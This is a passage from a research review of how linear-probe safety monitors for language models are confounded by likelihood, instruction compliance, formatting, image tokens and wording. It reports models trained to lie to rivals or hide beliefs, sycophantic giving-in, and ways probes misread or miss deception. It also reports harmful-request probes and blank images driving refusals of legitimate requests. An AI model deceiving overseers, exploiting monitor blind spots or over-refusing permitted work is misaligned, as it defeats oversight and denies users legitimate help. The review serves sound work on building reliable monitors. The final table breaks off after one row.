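The first confound is likelihood. Models usually give true answers higher probability than false ones, and in the original persona data the true answer was more likely in about 83% of pairs. The test reverses this with a 17-round game in which wrong answers earn points and most of the model's earlier replies are wrong, so by the last round the model is almost certain to give another wrong answer.

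The persona-belief test describes a character named Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and whose reply may agree or disagree with that belief. A probe that tracks the character's belief would classify 13 as the honest answer, even though the model isn't instructed to give it.

The third confound is compliance with instructions. The model must put its answer to a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so only the false answer follows the instruction. Other examples require round brackets, and there the true answer has square brackets and the false one has round brackets. The shape of the brackets therefore doesn't predict the label, but whether they match the instruction does, so the test uses formatting to measure a semantic property.

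| Probe on Llama, by training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Shared persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 | 0.819 |
| Follow-up question | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| Facts in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
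| Facts plus instructed wrong answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

Confounding with compliance was the most widespread problem, and the instruction-pair probe's training data could produce it directly. If the inserted facts are all true, as von Klinski and colleagues describe, stating them follows the honest instruction and violates the deceptive one, so "deceptive" and "disobedient" apply to the same examples. Leaving out the last five tokens hides only part of the conflict between the facts and the deceptive instruction.

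However, the compliance test does not predict which probes fail under a shared persona prompt. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score in the table, but its AUROC dropped by only 0.005 under that prompt. Obeying a rule about brackets may differ from staying in character, and a probe could be sensitive to only one of them.

The last row is better evidence that these confounds contribute to the failures. It shows a new probe that the researchers trained on facts in chat format, plus yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. The training data includes both answers, labeled by whether they are true, so the honest answer is the disobedient and unlikely one. With these questions added, the AUROC under the shared persona prompt rose from 0.885 to 0.976, and a version trained without any extra subject matter did about as well.

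The new probe's perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are less surprising, because the researchers designed its training data to separate those two properties from truth. It was the only probe with an average AUROC of at least 0.900 in all three models with both the original prompts and the shared persona prompt. But its AUROC for the British wizard persona in Gemma 3 was 0.693 under the shared prompt. More confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

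### When truth and the required answer are the same label

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how completely a probe can track a confound of this kind. In a simple game, the system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. A truth probe is trained to predict the secret bit using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the bit always equals the required answer, so the probe could learn to track either one.

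In conversations with rivals, the required answer is the reverse of the truth. The same scores therefore satisfy

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the secret bit, though someone monitoring the model with only the first probe could take its result as a sign that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

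This second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The probe may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt, rather than anything like a belief. Training on allies doesn't always cause a reversal, either. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit, the ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

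Jayabahu also varied the system prompt without changing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. With a new probe trained for each of 14 prompts, the AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single fixed probe, trained on a separate reference prompt, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials. For one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on allies. Retraining the probe for each prompt would have made the model seem far more sensitive to wording than it does with the fixed probe.

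### What 2,000 probes show about prompts

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with the instruction-pair recipe, varying the system prompts, factual statements, layers and rules for selecting tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
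| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

They conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. On this view, the type of intention depends on the prompt, and changing the facts alters only what the model lies about. They wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and tested each probe on responses showing each type. For 8 of the 16 types, the probe made for that type was among the three best at detecting it, whereas chance would produce three such types.

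The probes would also get this result if they mainly detected instructions. For the 16-type test, the researchers told the model either to engage in a type of deception or not to, so its instructions again predicted the label. The wording differed from the training prompts, so the probes weren't simply matching phrases, but they could still have recognized similar instructions. Noël's directions, which were for evaluation awareness rather than deception, also changed greatly with the wording of the prompt.

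One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples fits the compliance explanation. The system prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. The standard probe flags a truthful admission as deceptive. The researchers suggest the probe may be responding to whether honesty is appropriate in that role. On the dataset with many such roles, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374. The best specialized probe reached 0.697, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

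The tiny share for token selection may be compatible with the large effects of reading different tokens described above, because in this recipe every reply token comes after the same instruction and can attend to it. Many tokens could therefore carry information about which instruction was given. The analysis also measures an average effect, and effects that vary between datasets partly disappear when averaged. In the experiment with fixed sentences, for example, switching from the whole response to the last four tokens raised the AUROC by 0.356 for original responses and lowered it by 0.043 for fixed sentences. The shares also depend on the range of options tried, so a set of nearly identical prompts would have explained much less.

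### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The reply itself can also reveal the label. Boxo and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes used as safety monitors can come to depend on clues in the text and do significantly worse once the clues are removed. Instruction pairs avoid this during training, but test sets often lack this control. In one instruction pair that Bajwa and Poesio display token by token, only the persona in the system prompt differs, so different scores on the same words must come from the context.

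Al Zami and colleagues found that lies in one dataset of Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest responses, can be detected without using any activations. In this dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they have been shown to know. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916.

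They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama. To build the directions they tested, they had the model play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations. At Llama's middle layer, these directions separated lies from honest replies no better than random directions might.

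They then built a direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after every question, so the replies to both groups had the same wording. This direction separated lies from honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third and not in a fourth. The questions themselves may have contributed, since a classifier given only their text could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time, and 86% of the time in a more closely matched set.

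### Role-play and the definition of a lie

Whether a probe has failed also depends on what counts as a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model playing a deceptive character may not intend to mislead anyone, much like an actor. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had trouble getting it to drop the claim. With more far-fetched characters, asking the model to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its claim was false but not a lie, and a probe would be right to score it as honest.

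Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by judging every answer against the ordinary assistant's beliefs, because a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model is in character. By this standard, a probe that follows the persona's beliefs has failed. That failure is weaker evidence about whether the probe could detect a model that deceives people for its own ends.

Cooney and colleagues removed the instruction to lie by training models to hide things, such as a belief about the user's gender. They used a system prompt to generate examples of this behaviour, then trained the models on those examples without the prompt. The trained models revealed the hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. For two detectors based on activations and one based on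 output probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these trained lies.

One would expect this if the detectors depended on an explicit instruction, but trained lies may also differ from prompted ones inside the model. Restoring the original system prompt before both the lies and the honest answers would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovered, that would mean the detectors need the instruction to be present, even when it does not predict which answers are lies.

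## Image tokens and refusal signals in vision-language models

Attaching an image to a prompt often adds hundreds of tokens, far more than most chat templates do. A probe on a vision-language model can therefore pick up the presence or size of an image as easily as the length of a text.

### How a picture becomes tokens

In the usual design, a separate network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns them into vectors. A smaller network, the projector, converts these to the number of dimensions the language model uses. The prompt contains a run of identical placeholder tokens, one per image vector, typically between opening and closing markers. Before the language model's first layer, the software replaces the placeholders' starting vectors with the image vectors, and the layers then process image and text positions together.

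*Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (Hannan, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's Llama 3.2 keeps image vectors out of the text sequence and instead lets text tokens attend to them at fixed intervals. A larger image therefore doesn't change the positions of later text tokens.

The number of image tokens depends on the model as well as the picture. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, give these counts:

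| Model | Smallest image | 1024 × 768 image | Largest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 260 | 260 | 1,037 (four copies) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 579 | 579 | 2,313 (four copies) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 194 | 770 | 3,074 (one larger image) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 259 | 3,331 | 3,331 |

In Gemma and LLaVA, each picture takes a fixed number of tokens, so the total number of image tokens depends only on the number of pictures. In Qwen3-VL, the count grows with the picture's area. The figure of 770 fits one token for each 32 × 32 pixel square in a 32 × 24 grid, which gives 768, plus an opening and a closing marker.

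A question placed after an image starts 576 tokens later if the image takes up 770 tokens than if it takes up 194. Qwen-VL models number image positions by row and column, so the position numbers of later text increase by less than the image's token count, but they still depend on the image's size.

### When resolution gives away the label

In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a probe on Qwen3-VL to detect pictures of weapons. The 500 weapon pictures come from a news archive and measure 1024 × 768 pixels. The 500 harmless pictures are web thumbnails of 512 × 384 pixels. The same question follows every picture and takes 20 tokens, including the template.

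Suppose that every image token has a component of 10 along a direction that distinguishes images from text, and text tokens have none. Suppose also that the first token has a component of 2,000 along a separate direction, as in the earlier illustration of massive activations. Averaging over all tokens gives:

| | Weapon pictures | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 770 | 194 |
| All tokens | 790 | 214 |
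| Average along the image direction | 9.75 | 9.07 |
| Average along the first token's direction | 2.53 | 9.35 |

Each of the last two rows separates the classes perfectly, whatever the pictures show. The token count alone has an AUROC of 1.

Resizing all pictures to the same dimensions gives them the same number of image tokens. Hannan and colleagues did this when they probed for properties such as the largest object in a picture. But an enlarged thumbnail is blurrier than an original of the same size, so a probe could still tell the sources apart. It would be better to shrink the large pictures first, then save every picture at both sizes.

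Images with the same pixel dimensions can still differ in ways that reveal their labels. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier given only simple pixel statistics had an AUROC of 0.989 on one public safety benchmark and 1.000 on another. On a third benchmark, MSSBench, each photograph appears with several requests but always has the same label. File size in bytes was enough to identify the photograph, and so to predict every label. After the researchers re-encoded all the photographs at 448 × 448 pixels, file size still predicted 99.8% of the labels.

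### A blank image and the refusal threshold

To test the effect of an image with no content, Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a plain white 1024 × 768 image to requests that never mention an image. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, giving 22 settings. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

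They measured each model's refusal threshold with a formula from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests refused and *F* the share of harmless requests refused. To avoid shares of exactly 0 or 1, they add 0.5 to each number of refusals and 1 to each number of requests. Then

refusal threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

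shift = c with text only − c with the image

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive shift means the model refuses more. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful and 40.0% of harmless requests with text only, which gives a threshold of −0.52. With the blank image it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, which gives −1.25. The shift is therefore +0.73.

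The blank image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making the model stricter in 10 and looser in 7. Zhang, Feng and colleagues can't explain why the direction differs. Refusals changed clearly for both sets of requests in 14 settings, and rose or fell together in each. A second judge found clear shifts in 18 settings.

These results conflict only partly with an earlier study of ten open models, in which Li and colleagues found that refusal depends primarily on the text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect, but with the blank image, Gemma-3-12B still refused 92.5% of harmful requests and only 15.6% of harmless ones. The text therefore still largely determined which requests the model refused, while the image changed how readily it refused.

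### Presence matters more than token count

The shift could have come from the added length. To test this, the researchers replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same token count. They scored this comparison in 15 of the 17 settings with a clear shift. In 11 of the 15, the filler did not reproduce the effect. It moved the threshold much less in nine and in the opposite direction in two. In the other four, it moved the threshold about as far as the image or further, so added length could explain the shift there. The two models below show the contrast:

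| Model | Added tokens | Shift with blank image | Shift with filler text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 194 | +0.76 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 770 | +0.74 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 3,074 | +0.77 | +0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 260 | +0.65 | +0.85 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 519 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1,037 | +0.67 | +0.91 |

Image size had little effect in most models. Twelve of the 15 settings allowed an image smaller than the standard one, and in 11 of those the smallest image produced at least 77% of the standard image's shift. Changing the size or number of blank images never reversed the direction of the shift in any of the 15 settings. In six settings, though, the largest input had a clearly different effect from the smallest. Across all 22 settings, the shift from an ordinary photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift from the blank image.

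If the harmful requests in a dataset come with pictures and the harmless ones are plain text, a probe could separate them by detecting the image, even if filler text is added to the harmless requests to match token counts. Running every request in both classes with text only, with a blank image and with a real picture would reveal this. If the blank image raises a harmfulness probe's score on harmless requests, the probe is responding to something other than harm.

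### What happens to the internal refusal signal

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also measured the refusal signal that Zhao and colleagues had found at the last input token of text models. They used text-only requests to estimate how the signal relates to the refusal rate in five vision-language models. They then used the signal's values with the blank image to predict how much the refusal rate for harmless requests would change. The table shows the results in percentage points. "Clean" and "Mixed" are two versions of LLaVA-1.5 released alongside VLGuard, a safety dataset for vision-language models.

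| Model | Observed change in refusals | Change predicted from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In the first three models, the signal moved in the same direction as refusals, though in MiMo-VL it predicted twice the actual change. In the last two models, it hardly moved. Good results on text did not predict this. On text alone, the signal distinguished refused from answered requests in Kimi-VL with an AUROC of 0.94, the highest of the three values reported.

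The model's behaviour changed along with the signal, so the change in the signal isn't necessarily an artifact. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image changes the last input token's activation at layer 18. Adding the average change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100 harmless requests, and subtracting it from requests with the image lowered them from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. A probe that responds to the blank image can therefore correctly predict a refusal, but the same response would be an error in a probe meant to detect harmful requests.

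An image can affect only the text tokens that come after it, because tokens cannot attend to later ones. When the image follows the request, the request's activations are therefore exactly the same as with text only. The blank image still clearly shifted the threshold in 14 of the 19 settings with this order. A probe on the last instruction token would give the same score with and without the image in these settings, even where the model's refusals changed considerably.

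In another experiment, the researchers left the image in the prompt but prevented all later tokens from attending to it. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 46 of 100 harmless requests without the image, 82 with it, and 55 with attention to it blocked. The remaining difference of nine between the blocked and no-image conditions can't come from the image's content, because the image followed the request and no later token could attend to it. The difference may come from the shifted positions of the later tokens or from the block itself, and no control separates the two.

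### Attention sinks on uninformative patches

Image tokens can become attention sinks, as BOS tokens and line breaks do. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high attention to the same few image tokens whether the current word was "knife" or "cup". These tokens had massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same coordinates as for BOS. They were mostly in the background of the picture.

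Kang and colleagues classify a token as a sink if the larger of those coordinates is at least 20 times the root mean square of all the token's coordinates. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, that coordinate accounts for at least 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the squared length.

When they stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks therefore contributed little to the answers, though their activations could still hold information. Unlike the BOS token, an image token can attend to earlier parts of the picture, and Zhu and colleagues cite recent evidence that sinks can carry global information.

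The sinks don't seem to come from the vision encoder. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the encoder's own high-norm tokens do not become the language model's sinks. The tokens that do become sinks are already more than 0.95 similar across images before the first layer.

Visual sinks matter for probes that average over image positions, such as those in *Line of Sight* (2025). Leaving out the first token of the prompt does not remove these sinks. If their number stays the same, their share of the average shrinks as the image gets more tokens, but their number may vary with the amount of plain background.

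Rescaling each coordinate to the same spread across the training examples can limit the influence of the largest coordinates. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) calls this step essential for its vision-language probes, because without it their accuracy reflected the activations' scale more than their content. Rescaling does not remove a link between resolution and the label.

### The end-of-image token

In some models, the end-of-image token, a structural marker, holds most of the image information that text tokens need. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared models trained from scratch to produce both text and images, such as Chameleon and Emu3, with models built on an existing language model, such as LLaVA. They blocked text tokens from attending to the end-of-image token in one test and to all the image tokens before it in another. The table shows caption quality scores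 on the MS-COCO dataset (higher is better).

| Model | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon and Emu3, blocking the single marker did more damage than blocking all the image tokens, except on a question-answering test where the reverse was true for Emu3. In LLaVA, the marker hardly mattered.

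Replacing the marker's activation with one from a picture of a different animal made the new animal more likely than the original in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but had no effect in LLaVA.

Discarding special tokens is sensible in many text probes, but in Chameleon it would remove the end-of-image token, which holds the best summary of the image. In LLaVA, a probe that read only this token would miss most of the image's content. The token can also hold format information from the tokens before it, as a template token can.

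The attention a token receives is a poor guide to how much information it holds about a picture's content. Emu3 has tokens that specify the picture's resolution, and in some layers they received 10% to 40% of the attention from text to the image part of the prompt. Pictures of the same kind of animal did not have similar activations at these tokens, so the tokens held almost no information about what the picture showed. A probe could still use the resolution information in them if resolution predicts the label.

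### Safety probes and the number of image tokens

A limited search found no study of safety probes on vision-language models that tested whether the number of image tokens alone predicts the label. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues came closest by holding that number equal within pairs of examples. They trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, using 198 photographs that each appeared with one benign and one harmful request. To test how much the text alone revealed, they replaced each photograph with a gray image of the same resolution, so both requests in a pair had the same image and the same number of image tokens.

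The Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.9645 with the gray image, compared with 0.9390 for a probe at the same layer with the real photographs. The wording of the request was enough to produce the gray-image score, which neither the picture's content nor its token count could explain.

Length caused a different problem during activation extraction. Image tokens that come before a request can't depend on it, yet in Qwen3-VL their activations changed with the request. A meaningless placeholder as long as the real request also changed them, by 2.60 at the deepest layer, compared with 2.06 for removing the request. These changes came from rounding, because padding inputs to different lengths changes the order of the low-precision arithmetic. When the researchers padded all versions to the same length, the difference was exactly zero.

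They then built 600 groups of four examples, pairing each of two scenes, one safe and one hazardous, with each of two requests, one to act and one for a description. Only acting on the hazardous scene counted as unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture or only the text can rank the unsafe example first in at most half of the groups. The probes ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen and 93.0% for SmolVLM2.

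Token count alone can't explain these scores, because it depends only on the image and is subject to the same limit of one half. But if hazardous scenes tended to have higher resolution, a probe could identify unsafe examples by detecting a large image paired with a request to act, without recognizing the hazard. A classifier given the request and the number of image tokens, but not the image itself, would test for this.

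## How many published safety probes were affected

A limited search found no systematic count of how many published safety probes depend on formatting, so the rate is unknown. One can still count the probes that researchers have re-tested, and check how often a classifier given only the text does as well as a probe.

The closest thing to a census is Lin and Liu's *Position* (2026), which covers a different weakness, the failure of interpretability papers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Two coders, working from titles and abstracts, also found no such section among 30 papers, but they agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and say that the counts do not estimate how common the problem is.

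Research on brain recordings has come closer to counting affected papers. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) audited studies that decode what a person perceives, where the same stimuli can appear in both the training and test data. It covered a single dataset and found at least 18 affected publications. An audit of probes could also start from one popular dataset and trace the papers that used it.

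An audit of published probes would have to separate exposed probes from affected ones. A probe is exposed if surface properties of its dataset predict the label, and affected if its score changes when only those properties change. Exposure is much easier to measure because it needs no activations. For example, *Judging by the Cover* (2026) classified answers in TruthfulQA, a common truthfulness benchmark, as true or false using six surface features such as negation, hedging and length, with an AUROC of 0.715. Leaving out the number of negations lowered the AUROC to 0.641, while leaving out the word count lowered it only to 0.709. Every truth probe scored on the full benchmark is exposed to these cues, but this result doesn't show how many probes use them.

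### Sycophancy in the words of the reply

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth. In each conversation, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with one of ten stock phrases. The probe reads the end-of-turn token after the model's next reply and predicts whether the model gave in. GPT-5 supplied the labels, and the researchers removed the longest and shortest examples until both classes had the same average length.

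They also trained a classifier on word counts from the replies. The last column below, calculated from their rounded results, shows how much of the gap between the text classifier's score and a perfect score the probe closed.

| Model and type of sycophancy | Text classifier | Probe | Share of remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, factual | 0.97 | 0.98 | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 22% |
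| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 0.88 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 | 50% |

Baez and colleagues report that the probe led by 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma and by 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama. They conclude that the Gemma probe may rely partly on surface features, and that the Llama activations contain at least some information beyond surface features. Each test set had about 100 conversations, which is too few to establish a lead of 0.01, even when averaged over five random splits.

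The text classifier's success is not surprising. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversation, so the text contains nearly everything needed to predict them. For example, one Gemma reply that gave in begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and one that didn't begins "Okay, I understand you disagree." The probe's score is therefore weak evidence of an internal state that the reply does not reveal, although these results don't show that the probe picked up an artifact.

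The comparison matters more for the study's main claim, that Llama represents the two types of sycophancy differently. Part of the evidence is that a probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of only 0.61 on opinions. If Llama uses different phrases when it gives in on facts and on opinions, a word-count classifier would transfer badly too. Testing the text classifier across the two types would show whether wording alone could explain the drop, without a difference in representations.

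The last column of the table borrows an idea from Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, which places every probe score between a floor and a ceiling:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is what simple inputs predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. Garg defines all three scores as shares of variance explained, so using AUROCs and assuming a ceiling of 1 is only an analogy to Garg's method. Garg also re-analysed four well-known studies of whether models represent places, Othello positions, truth and who their users are. With a floor based only on the text, some findings held up, but for others the text accounted for most of the score.

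A lower score on new data doesn't by itself show that a probe had learned a shortcut, because the highest achievable score may have fallen too. In a statistical task where Garg could calculate this ceiling before and after a change in the data, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 because the new data contained less information about the answer, and the share recovered rose from 78% to 82%.

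Comparisons between probes and text baselines can also vary within one study. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes a model's decision about whether to intervene. Its probes beat word counts only modestly before the model reasoned, but substantially afterwards.

### Harmful requests and alarming words

Probes for harmful requests have had the most comparisons of this kind. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that these probes learned superficial patterns, such as trigger words and the way instructions are phrased. Classifiers based on word counts did equally well, and neither approach worked on new data. The models classified the same requests very accurately when asked directly, so they had information that the probes did not use.

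In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used prompts that make keyword matching harder. XSTest pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that contain the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, always testing them on types of prompt left out of training, and then applied them to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

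| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

The probes led by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

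Formatting probably doesn't explain the XSTest result. Tsatsos used no chat template, and prompt length alone predicted the class with an AUROC of 0.508, about chance. The probes averaged activations over the last eight tokens, which in the shortest prompts could include the first token and its massive activations, but this would help the probes only if prompt length differed between the classes.

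Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, matched the topic as well. Each of 70 pairs contains a harmful request and a legitimate one about the same subject in a similar form, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorized investigation. Schwarz trained probes on five models with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, and trained two text classifiers on the same requests. The first column below gives the text classifiers' AUROCs on other AdvBench requests and harmless XSTest prompts, and the second gives their AUROCs on the matched pairs. For the last column, Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest.

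| Classifier | Broad test | Matched pairs | Trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Word counts | 0.976 | 0.535 | 0.955 |
| Counts of short character sequences | 0.987 | 0.567 | 0.954 |

On the broad test, the text classifiers did almost as well as the probes. On the matched pairs, the text classifiers fell nearly to chance, while every probe scored at least 0.13 higher. The probes had therefore learned something beyond keywords, though much less than their original scores suggest. The last column shows that activations and text both contain enough information to separate the matched pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs cannot explain the lower scores.

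It is less clear whether activations help once matched training data are available. Schwarz's new probes, trained on three of the models, had higher AUROCs than word counts did. But in a separate test, the estimated changes in performance from adding activation-based predictions to text-based ones were slightly negative, with intervals that included zero.

Schwarz set each threshold so that the probe would catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests. On the matched pairs, the probes caught 94.3% to 100% of harmful requests at these thresholds, but they also blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of legitimate ones (69 of 70 for Llama). At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

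Schwarz's main explanation is that the probes respond to dangerous topics, a semantic confound. Missing template tokens or final punctuation can't explain the result, because Schwarz used no template and removed the final punctuation from every prompt. Length could still contribute. The probes take the maximum of each coordinate over up to 64 tokens, so the scores could shift if the matched requests are longer than XSTest prompts. Comparing false blocks among requests of equal length would test whether length contributes.

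### Length and item numbers in a larger audit

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, tested probes in 60 combinations of scenario, model and random seed, and found two formatting problems in their data. In a scenario that varied the conversational persona, the probes seemed to beat, by an average of 0.204, a baseline that scored the model's response. But response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama and 0.64 to 0.71 on the other models. Mistral was the only one of the four chat-model families with a probe that beat length, and the margin was 0.025.

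The second problem was in a scenario that presented requests as parts of an evaluation. The prompts included item numbers that correlated with the labels, so a probe could have used the numbers to predict the labels. The same requests also appeared in both the training and test data.

Li and colleagues ran a separate study in which they corrected the numbering and kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split. New probes on the last prompt token predicted whether the model's response would be unsafe, with AUROCs of 0.983 for Llama, 0.938 for Gemma, 0.899 for Mistral and 0.889 for Qwen3. Among harmful requests alone, the Llama probe still had an AUROC of 0.973, so it was not just separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The new study also changed the labels and the response format, so it can't show how much the item numbers had helped the old probes. Scoring the old probes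 on prompts with corrected numbers would show this.

### Reproducing a score

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected harmful content with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. It includes no test of transfer to other models. In August 2026, Khatri and Chan published a reproducibility study of this kind of probe across several model families. Khatri (2026) reports in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* that, in this study, changing the number of prompts processed together hardly affected the prompt activations.

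Reproduction can detect results that depend on one model or software setup, but it can't rule out a formatting artifact, because a new probe can find the same shortcut in the same benchmark. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) re-ran published probes that stop attacks during a response, and the original figures held within two percentage points on five of seven models. On Mistral, the released probe stopped 12% of 40 attacks instead of the reported 82%. A retrained probe stopped 80%, but it read layer 1 instead of layer 11.

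Khatri tested how batch size and arithmetic precision affect 768 probes for sentiment and spam. At the last prompt token, changing these settings never moved accuracy by more than 0.47 percentage points and changed only 0.076% of individual verdicts. When rounding led the model to write different text, 12.9% of verdicts during generation changed. Rounding is therefore not a serious confound for probes like these when the prompt is fixed, though none of them was designed to detect a safety concept.

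### The re-tested probes

The next table lists tests from this section and earlier ones. "Own" means the researchers tested a probe they built for the same study. "Wording" marks comparisons with text classifiers, which can succeed by picking up on vocabulary (related to meaning) or stock phrases (closer to formatting).

Several rows concern deception. Von Klinski and colleagues found that every earlier probe failed at least one of their confounder tests in at least one model, but those tests concern meaning, so they don't count as evidence of formatting artifacts. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that the instruction-pair probe often flagged harmless falsehoods, including sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and deceptive lines that the model had to recite or translate. The paper calls these cues surface features, but a false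 statement made without intent to deceive differs in meaning from a lie.

| Concept | Tested by | Control | Confound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness, from benchmarks and chats | Devbunova | Layout crossed with context | Formatting | Failed |
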